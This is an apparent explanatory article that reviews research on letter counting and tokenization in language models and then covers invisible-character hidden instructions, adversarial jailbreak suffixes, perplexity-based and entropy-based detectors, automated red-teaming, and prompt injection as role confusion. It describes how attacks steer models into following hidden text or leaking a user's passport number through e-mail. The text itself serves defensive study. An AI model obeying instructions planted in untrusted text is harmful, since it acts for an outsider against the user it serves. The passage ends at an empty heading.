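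In 2024 the standard example was counting the r's in "strawberry". Most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time, according to *AI keeps whiffing on this simple question* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). By November 2025 the leading models gave the right answer, but slight variations of the question still led to errors. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that an extra "r" and a distracting parenthesis made Google's Gemini answer wrongly. The paper also reports signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that it failed again when users switched to "cranberry".

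In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, Landymore (2026) describes how a video creator asked ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2026 how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word aloud with all four, and still insisted on three. It also identified itself as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger one but hadn't done so. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6, but it does hint that hidden spelling isn't the whole problem, since the model kept its answer after spelling out the word.

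*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Four of its tasks were short: give a string's length, find a letter in it, recognise a palindrome, and pick the longest of several strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, the models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results. Size helped a lot, with Qwen3.5 giving the right length 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 95.8% at 27 billion.

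Two other tasks stayed hard. When asked how many single-character edits turn one string into another, GPT-OSS-20B reached 89.0%, and no other model got above 43%. The models also had to copy the characters between two given positions in a document of several hundred words, and the best score was 6.75%. Reasoning text did not always help. For example, Qwen3.6-27B judged palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. An ordinary program does all of these tasks without error, so it is a better choice for exact counts or positions.

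*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes stronger models than these and measures how far a model can count before it becomes unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 without reasoning text and 622 with it, and GPT-5.4 reached 208 and 174. GPT-4 Turbo, from the period when models were known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", reached 25, though the word has only three. So models probably had trouble accessing the letters, or accessing and counting them at the same time.

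### How a model learns to spell

A language model can infer many of the letters in its tokens, even though it does not receive them individually. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) measured this with a small classifier that predicts from a token's embedding whether the token contains a particular letter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 84.0% of the time with embeddings from GPT-J and 75.5% with those from GPT-2. For a small model that they trained themselves, accuracy was 66.7%, and it was higher for short tokens than for long ones.

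They then trained the same small model on altered text. In one version, they replaced each token with a fixed random string, so that "dreams" and "dreaming" became "gkaswd" and "qwdmfans". The grammar stayed the same, but words with related meanings no longer shared letters, and the classifier's accuracy dropped to 53.8%. Much of a model's spelling knowledge thus seems to come from words with similar uses often sharing letters.

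Another version replaced each letter with a random one, which left no words. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 58.2%, and the tokenizer caused the difference. In the "picked pickled pickles" vocabulary, for example, the first merge joins "p" and "i", so the token "p" never comes right before the token "i". A model can learn something from such patterns about the letters at the edges of its tokens. With whole words as tokens, these patterns disappeared and accuracy was 50.0%.

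A model can hold information about a word's letters without using it. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) again used simple classifiers, this time to examine the internal states of 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Even when the prompt asked nothing about a word, the internal state at the word's own tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this information was already present in the embedding. When the prompt asked for the last letter, information about that letter also appeared at the position where the model was about to answer. Larger models had more information at this position, and the increase was confined to the later layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's tokens did (25.7 percentage points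 above a baseline, against 30.7). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it held more (43.4 against 34.4).

This fits the history of the strawberry question, if small models encode the letters but fail to use them in the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, that the models encode the information early and suppress it late. The small models in that study counted letters about as badly as random guessing, and some answered "1" nearly every time. But a classifier can only establish that information is present, and Acharya and colleagues leave open what produces the late signal.

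### The same text, cut differently

If hidden letters cause the errors, giving the model the letters should fix them. This doesn't require retraining, because a vocabulary usually allows many ways to split a string, though the tokenizer always picks one. For example, "cat" can be one token or two, "c" and "at". As with the fix for "fortawesome", only the tokens change.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into the usual tokens, into randomly chosen smaller tokens, and into single characters. The models had never trained on the last two versions. The better models lost less performance. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%. OLMo-2-7B kept only 73.1% and 62.0%, a substantial loss.

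Models without instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could not handle text split into unusual tokens. Given a question in single-character tokens, one began its reply "I aam glade tio hear". It had apparently understood the question but taken it for badly spelled text, and it continued in the same style. To test this, Zheng and colleagues showed Llama models a misspelled word in normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelled. Both the base model and the chat model did little better than chance. The chat model replies fluently because it has learned to answer a user's message without imitating its style.

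On some tasks that Zheng and colleagues designed to depend on spelling or digits, the unusual tokens helped Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Usual tokens | Alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials form a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Say what a piece of code does | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

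Tokens account for only part of the trouble models have with letters. In the first row, every letter was a separate token, and the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the time. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, all three models did worse with single-character tokens. The rest of the trouble may come from how little training models get on such tasks.

Evidence from ordinary tokens is mixed too. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length, which the tokenizer cuts into more and shorter pieces. Only 25 of their 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those, which supports the view that long tokens hide letters. They also found that accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This is weaker support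 than it seems, because words with more tokens are also longer, and if long tokens hide letters, single-token words should have been the hardest. Uzan and Pinter (2025) found in *CharBench* that the length of a word and the true count mattered more for counting errors than tokenization did. However, long tokens were associated with wrong answers to questions about a letter's position in a word.

Language models become less sensitive to how text is split into tokens as they train, but some sensitivity remains. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and measured how much its internal state changed when the same text was split in an unusual way. The change shrank over training in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The finished model solved some programming problems only when they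 were split into unusual tokens. A reviewer who tries to reproduce a failure from a copy of the text may therefore not succeed if the copy is split into different tokens.

### Decimals and long numbers

Another well-known error was judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization. The numbers are often split into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and the model compares the last tokens. This is plausible, but a model can also make this mistake in written-out reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a small Qwen model from 2024 compares 9.11 with 9.8. It writes that the whole-number parts are equal and that 11 is greater than 8, and concludes that .11 is greater than .8. A schoolchild can make the same mistake, so it does not require tokenization. A model's training text will also have included 9.11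 placed after 9.9, because that is the correct order for version numbers.

The case that tokenization causes errors is much stronger for long numbers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. People group digits from the right, as in 8,492,079,913, so each group stands for a fixed power of a thousand, whatever the length of the number. Regrouping the digits this way nearly doubled the score in the last row of the table.

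### Token boundaries and human readers

People also read by recognising familiar chunks rather than going letter by letter. In *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025) tested whether these chunks include a tokenizer's tokens. They used data from tasks in 17 languages where people had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. People do this faster just after a related word. For example, French readers recognised "morphine" in 628 milliseconds on average after "aspirine" and in 690 after "conclusion". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits both drug names before "ine", so they share a token.

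Haslett and colleagues first tested how shared tokens affect models. They compared GPT-4o's ratings of how closely two words are related with a standard measure based on the contexts in which words occur. The correlation was 0.220 for pairs with no token in common and 0.054 for pairs with one, because the model overrated the similarity of unrelated words that shared a token. For the human data, they took pairs that shared at least one letter and tested whether a shared token had an effect beyond that of the number of shared letters. It did at the ends of words, where people recognised a word faster if the shared ending was also a token. This held for all four tokenizers tested.

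A third test used English word associations. People given a word with few close relatives in meaning sometimes respond with one that only sounds similar. The overlaps in these responses followed token boundaries, and other shared strings of letters explained almost nothing more.

So tokens are closer to how people read than their origin in a compression method suggests. This result is only a correlation, though, because nobody compared how people read words cut at token boundaries and words cut elsewhere. Endings such as "-ine" are also frequent and often meaningful, and the reading-time analysis has no separate term for suffixes, so people may be responding to these endings, which the tokenizer may simply be good at finding. A reader who is asked about a word's fourth letter can also look at the word again, while a model has to recall the spelling.

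### Text that only the model receives

A text file stores each character as a number assigned by the Unicode standard, and display software looks up its shape in a font. Some characters have no shape and are invisible on screen. They control, for example, how neighbouring letters of an Indic script join, or whether several emoji form a single picture. The tokenizer doesn't use a font, so it turns these characters into tokens like any others.

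People who check samples of text will therefore miss them, however much they read. Whether such characters have any effect on a model is a separate question, and Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured it with 30 trivia questions. Each contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves used two ways of writing the hidden text and collected 8,308 answers from five models, including some to questions with nothing hidden in them. An answer counted as following the hidden text if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one:

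| Model | Without tools | With a tool for running code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made the difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters, which is far easier than reading them directly. But the table overstates the danger from an ordinary web page or email. In three of the four conditions behind these figures, the system prompt told the model that hidden characters were present, and in two of those it also explained how to decode them. Without any such hint the rate was at most 1.1% without tools and between 0 and 11% with them. With both tools and hints, it reached 98 to 100% in the worst combinations. Those last figures measure what a model can do when somebody points it to the hidden text. They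 matter where an outsider can also write part of the instructions, such as the description of a tool. (Why models follow instructions in untrusted text at all is a matter for the section on role labels.)

Wording had opposite effects on different models. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 followed the hidden text less often when it demanded that they ignore all earlier instructions than when it made a plain request (23.9% against 32.0% for Claude Opus 4, and 6.1% against 11.8% for GPT-5.2). Claude Sonnet 4 followed the demand more often (59.6% against 43.7%). Each model was also more susceptible to one of the two ways of hiding text, so a test that used only one could have missed a model's failure with the other. Graves tested only harmless one-word answers on five models that are now old, so the rates may not carry over to current models or to requests that a model has reason to refuse.

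### Invisible marks with a purpose

Invisible characters also have honest uses. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use them to find out whether somebody has fine-tuned a model on an author's documents. The author adds an invisible mark to the documents in two parts, a cue and a reply, and later gives the model text with only the cue. If the model was trained on the documents, it tends to produce the reply.

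To rule out coincidence, the author draws the mark at random from $K$ candidates and never publishes the others. If the model has not seen the documents, the published mark is no more likely than any other to get the most replies, so the probability that it does is at most $1/K$, or 1% with 99 unused marks. In tests on two open models, with 40 to 60 marked documents among 1,000, the method detected 96.7% of the marks, and no unused mark produced a reply in more than 100,000 attempts.

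The marks also survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data and passed through the chat interfaces of ChatGPT and others. This helps authors but makes training data harder to review, because a model can learn to respond to a sequence that is invisible in every document and that routine cleaning will not remove. Li and colleagues point out that someone who knows about the marks can strip them easily.

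Odd characters can also appear by accident. In April 2025 an education company reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini left unusual narrow spaces in long answers. The spaces looked normal and survived pasting into Google Docs, and people took them for a secret watermark. OpenAI described them as a side effect of training. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode in a study of deliberate watermarks, which insert invisible characters or swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".

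### Filtering the text and showing what is left

The obvious remedy is to normalise text before it reaches the tokenizer by replacing equivalent characters with one standard version, but Unicode normalisation alone may not be enough. Nemecek and colleagues found that the mildest standard form removes almost nothing, and that a stronger one replaces typographic variants such as full-width letters but leaves invisible characters in place. Some programs drop these invisible characters when text is copied and pasted. To remove everything, the researchers had to delete the characters that software may ignore, map look-alikes to a common form, and standardise the variants and spaces.

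Doing all that to every text would damage some of them. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character breaks some Indic text and many emoji, and recommends filtering for the patterns that hidden messages use instead. English-language forms and most source code don't need such characters, so it is simpler there to reject any text that contains them and tell the sender why. Look-alike letters need more care, because a Cyrillic letter is suspicious inside an English word but normal in a Russian one.

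No filter will anticipate every pattern, so reviewers also need to see the text that the model receives. The display should start from the tokens, after filtering, and print a visible label for each invisible one, because an ordinary preview of the document would hide the same characters again. It should also mark token boundaries, since the same string can be split into tokens in different ways, which can lead to different answers. A two-line question that takes several hundred tokens also deserves a second look. If reviewers find something unexpected, they can test its counterfactual effect. For models with tools, Graves also suggests flagging any program that decodes invisible characters, because reviewers can see that code even when the message is hidden.

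## Adversarial suffixes: meaningless strings that change a model's answer

A reader cannot see an invisible character, but could hardly miss an adversarial suffix. It is typically a run of word fragments, stray punctuation and odd capitals at the end of a clear request. Most people would take it for a pasting error and judge the prompt by the request alone. A language model, however, may refuse the request without the suffix and answer it with the suffix. Automated search finds these strings. Nobody put their effect into the model, unlike that of the planted triggers in a later section. (Images can carry comparable patterns that people cannot see at all, which the section on documents and pictures covers.)

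In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how the strings work. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful requests, producing almost 900,000 prompts. Each suffix came from a search aimed at a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A string that works on over a hundred requests can't depend much on their wording, so the researchers looked for a common mechanism. They repeated some tests on two other small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

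### The last tokens before the answer

In a chat, the software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's answer begins (see the section on role labels). The model generates the first token of its answer from its internal state at the last of these tokens. Information from the suffix can reach that state only through attention.

Ben-Tov and colleagues first took 1,000 prompts where a suffix had succeeded and set the attention from the suffix to the final tokens to zero in every layer. Almost every attack then failed. When they blocked attention from the suffix to other positions, such as the opening words of the answer, attacks failed only occasionally.

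The suffix might only get the model to open with an agreeable phrase, after which the model continues in the same way. To check this, the researchers supplied such an opening themselves and blocked the route again. With most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The suffix therefore also affects what the model writes after the opening.

They then tried the reverse. They paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones that contained the same request, and copied the attention output at the final tokens from the successful run into the failed one. The failed prompt kept its own suffix, but the model now complied in most cases. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer made it comply only slightly more often.

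These tests establish that the route matters. To measure how much of the traffic on it comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score. It is the share of the attention output at the last position before the answer that comes from a given stretch of text. Let $\mathbf{y}_j$ be the vector that token $j$ adds to this output in one layer (its value vector times its attention weight, summed over heads), and let $\mathbf{o}$ be the sum over all tokens. The dominance of a stretch $T$ is

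$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{j\in T}\mathbf{y}_j\big)\cdot\mathbf{o}}{\lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert^2}$$

This is the contribution $c_{ij}$ from the first section, added up over the tokens in $T$. Suppose the suffix adds (3, 3) and the rest of the prompt adds (1, 0). The total is (4, 3), which has a squared length of 25, so the suffix has a dominance of (3·4 + 3·3)/25 = 0.84 and the rest has 0.16.

The researchers put six kinds of text after the same 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, unrelated facts, instructions about style, insistent demands for a harmless opening, handwritten attempts to make the model comply, and 100 of the adversarial suffixes. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the other texts, including the handwritten attempts. The request's influence also faded. In one example, it began to shrink after the seventh layer,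 and the suffix became dominant after the fifteenth. A human reader, by contrast, focuses on the request and disregards the suffix.

If little of the request reaches the position where the answer starts, little there will trigger a refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) fits this account. It uses a "refusal direction", a direction in the model's internal states associated with refusing. How far a suffix pushed the state away from that direction was the suffix property most strongly linked to whether the suffix carried over to other cases.

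The dominance score also picks up differences between suffixes that don't show in the model's answers. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests on which it worked was 0.55, and a similar test on Qwen2.5 gave 0.62. The trend held when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused. A red-teamer who tries two suffixes on one request and gets two refusals may conclude that both are harmless, even if one of them works on many other requests.

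### Turning down the largest contributions

The defence that Ben-Tov and colleagues propose follows from the mechanism. They take all the contributions from the user's text to the final tokens, select the 1% with the largest attention weights, and shrink them to a tenth. This needs no retraining, and nobody has to know where a suffix starts or whether there is one. They measured the cost with AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test:

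| Model | Successful attacks | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The researchers sampled the prompts to produce the starting rate of 60%, so it is not a property of the models. The losses on ordinary tasks are small. A bigger worry is that the suffixes came from searches against the unprotected models, and a new search against a protected model might find other suffixes that work.

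### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter works without changing the model. It uses a language model to measure the perplexity of incoming text and rejects anything above a threshold. This works on gibberish because very few of its tokens are likely to follow the ones before. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), gibberish suffixes had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with a median of 23 for readable ones. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 cut the success rate of the gibberish suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%.

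A long, ordinary prompt can dilute the score of a short suffix, so some filters score short windows of text instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team tested this on e-mails with hidden instructions. With windows of 20 tokens, the filter caught 81% of random-token attacks without flagging any harmless e-mails, and 90.5% when the team accepted false alarms on 0.5% of harmless e-mails.

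However, perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, and plenty of legitimate text is unpredictable. Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as likely false alarms, though they didn't measure how often these occur. In code, for example, a model can't predict a randomly generated key or an invented variable name from what comes before it, so those tokens are improbable even when the program is legitimate. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, reports that Alon and Kamfonas found a high rate of false alarms with filters that rely on perplexity alone.

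Perplexity filters can also wrongly reject short texts. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) scored three sentences with GPT-2. The perplexity was 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". To a reader, the second sentence means the opposite of the first, and the third has a minor typo. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject only the third.

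Fluent attacks are harder to filter out. In the *Logit-Gap Steering* test, the filter lowered the success rate of readable suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. People also have trouble detecting fluent manipulation. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had annotators look for answers that had been manipulated to get better marks from an automatic judge. They spotted inserted stock phrases nearly every time, but flagged only 14% of the fluently manipulated answers, hardly more than the 12% of untouched answers they flagged.

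Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, designed a test in which overall perplexity would not distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. They took 1,012 attacks of five kinds and chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities were spread like those of the fluent attacks. Given a random attack and a random harmless prompt, overall perplexity ranked the attack higher 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, which is about chance. The best windowed filters ranked the attack higher 77% to 91% of the time.

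Their own detector looks for the point where the text changes character. At each position it calculates the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average surprisal the model expects from the next token. It converts this into a deviation $Z_t$ from the typical value in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

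A single odd token raises the total only briefly, but a lasting shift keeps raising it until it reaches the alarm threshold. If the deviations are 2, −2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the running total is 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. With a threshold of 3, the fifth token triggers the alarm, even though the first has the largest deviation.

On the same ranking test, the detector scored 82% to 91% and matched or beat the best windowed filter on five of six models. Most of the improvement seems to come from the running total. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of surprisal did better than one of entropy. Every alarm the entropy detector raised on attacks against that model came inside the suffix, so a reviewer would know which passage to delete to test whether it changed the model's answer.

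About a fifth of the alarms on Llama-2-7B came from harmless prompts, even though half of the prompts were attacks. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, false alarms would make up a much larger share, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried using the detector as a first stage that decides which prompts go to a slower safety classifier. In a stream with 4.2% attacks, this avoided up to 42.2% of the calls to one such classifier without making overall detection worse. The detector needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

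Another defence in the survey, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt and checks whether what remains is harmful. Human readers do something similar without thinking when they ignore the noise and judge the request. Erase-and-check takes extra computation for every prompt, but it doesn't depend on the suffix looking strange.

### Do suffixes still work on frontier models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or old open models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested whether strings found on one such model also work on stronger ones. The models in this setting are agents, which can act through tools such as e-mail. The meaningless strings surround an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction.

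The strings came from a search on Qwen3-4B, where the selected ones worked in 47.5% to 61.3% of attempts. On three larger Qwen3 models they worked in 22% to 36%. They worked in at most 7.7% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So models in the same family share the weakness, and someone who can search only on an open model gets little use out of the strings on other families.

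Even small changes to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes made for a model failed completely on versions of the same model with a small trained add-on. This doesn't mean the modified versions are safe, because other suffixes may work on them. Failing to find a suffix in a search doesn't prove a model is safe either. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) found no short suffixes that badly degraded two diffusion models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. But the signal used to guide the search was erratic in these models, and longer strings and bigger searches remain untested.

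A search run directly on a frontier model gives better evidence, and Google DeepMind was in a position to do one. Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.0 and then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5, which had training on examples of such attacks. Success meant that the model leaked a user's passport number through e-mail or a calendar:

| Attack text | E-mail: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
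|---|---|---|
| Request followed by random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Readable text, first method | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Readable text, second method | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |

Training stopped almost all the attacks that a reader would find bizarre but was much less effective against those that read like normal text. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability offset some of the benefit against readable attacks. A set of old attacks that had succeeded in 92% of cases on Gemini 2.0 succeeded in only 18% on Gemini 2.5, but the team would have overestimated the newer model's security if it had not also searched for new attacks. Adding a written warning after the untrusted text cut the highest attack success rate in the table from 94.6% to 6.2%.

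Readable text was also the bigger problem for GPT-5. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, attacks that GPT-5 itself wrote succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, but with several attempts the best method succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models and found that misleading suggestions worked on all of them.

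All the frontier models in the suffix tests are from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. On this evidence, gibberish suffixes are now a minor threat to well-defended frontier models but still a practical one to open models, because anyone can run the search for suffixes directly on those.

### What people and automated searches find

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs such as suffixes. It adds that people have devised strategies that work on many models but that automated methods do not come up with by themselves, such as spreading an attack over several turns of a conversation.

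*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and human attempts on a set of challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most of them, particularly those that reward systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better when a challenge called for creative reasoning. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that chooses attacks from a library, which succeeded in 75% of cases with only human-devised attacks and 78% with only machine-devised ones. With both, it succeeded in 82% or 86% (the paper gives both figures). This suggests that the two kinds of attack expose partly different faults, although the improvement might come simply from having a larger library.

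Success rates alone can't show whether people or programs are better at finding faults. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains, entrants in open competitions range from experts to people who submit spam, which lowers the human average. A program may make orders of magnitude more attempts, so its success rate per attempt can look poor even if it finds more faults in less time.

Speed is a major reason for automation. Shi and colleagues found their first successful hidden instructions against Gemini by hand, then automated the work because the models changed quickly and their replies varied too much for manual testing to keep up.

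Automated searches for attacks can also go wrong. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge attacks during the search, and only 52.3% of the attacks it counted as successful on Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29.4% of those on GPT-5. Their final results don't depend on this judge, because a program checked outcomes such as whether an e-mail had been sent. Some attacking models also refused to write attacks, or wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. A search can also have a high success rate while finding only a narrow range of attacks, which is why *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks the variety of attacks as well.

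People still decide what an automated search looks for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated exercises and methods, and found large differences in the instructions. They then gave one attacking model 45 sets of instructions, based on five real templates, and kept everything else the same. Across 22,500 attacks on five open models, very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successes than intermediate ones. Success rates were higher for instructions that included examples and lower for instructions that defined the harm. Examples and definitions varied only between the five templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of these last two results.

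The instructions also limit which harms an exercise can find. If the instructions name only physical harm, a low success rate is no evidence about psychological harm, however many attacks the program tries. Feffer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers to publish their instructions with their results.

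## Role labels and writing style: how a model judges who is speaking

The attacks on Gemini put instructions into e-mails that the model was supposed to read but not obey. Researchers call this prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model follows an instruction from an outside source instead of doing what the user asked. A person who reads a letter aloud for a colleague is unlikely to confuse instructions in the letter with the colleague's request, because the letter is on paper and the request is spoken. A language model receives the outside text and the user's request as tokens in a single sequence, where labels mark who each part comes from.

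### Labels in the token stream

A chat window shows separate messages. The model's input, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, is one continuous text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of tools, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. Software inserts role labels between these parts. Here is the start of a short prompt in the format of Llama 3, with the special tokens described in words:

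| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of text | a marker | 0 |
| System label | a marker, "system", a marker | 1–3 |
| Developer's instruction | "Extract verbs from input" | 4–7 |
| End of turn | a marker | 8 |
| User label | a marker, "user", a marker | 9–11 |
| User's text | "Translate" and so on | from 12 |

The software ends the prompt with an assistant label, and the model writes what comes next. Users of commercial services normally can't add labels themselves. If they type a label's characters, the software can split them into ordinary tokens.

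Role labels began as a prompting trick. In 2020, GPT-3 might continue the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" instead of answering it, so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" to make their prompts look like dialogue. ChatGPT replaced these words with labels that software inserts. Developers later added a tool label for web pages and other outside material, and a reasoning label.

Each label is supposed to carry a certain authority. System text outranks user text, which is a request to carry out. The model should treat tool text as information and never as orders. It should trust its own reasoning and act on the conclusions, since it would otherwise have to work everything out again. OpenAI sets out such a ranking in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction's authority level determines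 what happens when instructions conflict. The 2024 version of the Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information. The October 2026 revision still has a chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Nothing in the network enforces the ranking. Label tokens pass through the same layers as all other tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean from training.

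### The role probes

To find out which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text, Ye and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers like the ones trained to detect letters from models' internal states. Training the probes on real conversations would not have worked, because text under a user label is mostly questions and requests, while text under a reasoning label is mostly analysis. A probe could have learned to detect the writing style instead of the label.

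Instead, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A snippet such as "Beginners BBQ Class!" therefore appeared five times with the same words. They added filler text where necessary so that the passages also stood at comparable positions. The probe then learned to predict the label from the internal state $\mathbf{h}_t$ at each token $t$ of the passage:

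$$P(r\mid\mathbf{h}_t)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_r\cdot\mathbf{h}_t+b_r)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\mathbf{w}_s\cdot\mathbf{h}_t+b_s)}$$

Here $r$ is one of the five roles, the sum runs over all of them, and the probe learns the vectors $\mathbf{w}$ and the numbers $b$ in training. Since the words were the same under every label, the probe could identify the role only from the label's effect on the internal state.

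They applied the probes to a conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The model's reasoning begins "The user wants a concise yet informative answer". Ye and colleagues ran the conversation with its correct labels, with no labels, and with everything under a single user label. The table gives the average probability of the role in which each kind of text was originally written:

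| Original role of the text | Correct labels | No labels | All under the user label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

In the last column, the reasoning text has a user label, but the probe gave the user role only 2%, so the label did not determine the role. Text that sounds like reasoning apparently changes the model's internal state in much the same way as a reasoning label does, and more strongly than a contradictory label does.

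The reasoning figures come from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues note separates its roles unusually well. Most other models they tried separate reasoning less cleanly. The evidence for user text is broader, covering 200 conversations and four open models. When the conversations were put under a tool label, the average probability that the users' messages belonged to the user role fell only from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b and from 83.6% to 75.7% in Qwen3-30B, with the other two models in between. The probability of the tool role stayed below 20% throughout.

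People who supply text to a model can exploit this confusion. Ye and colleagues report that most closed frontier models now withstand the method they tried. But they think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, and still don't properly use the role labels to identify who is speaking.

### What a probe can show

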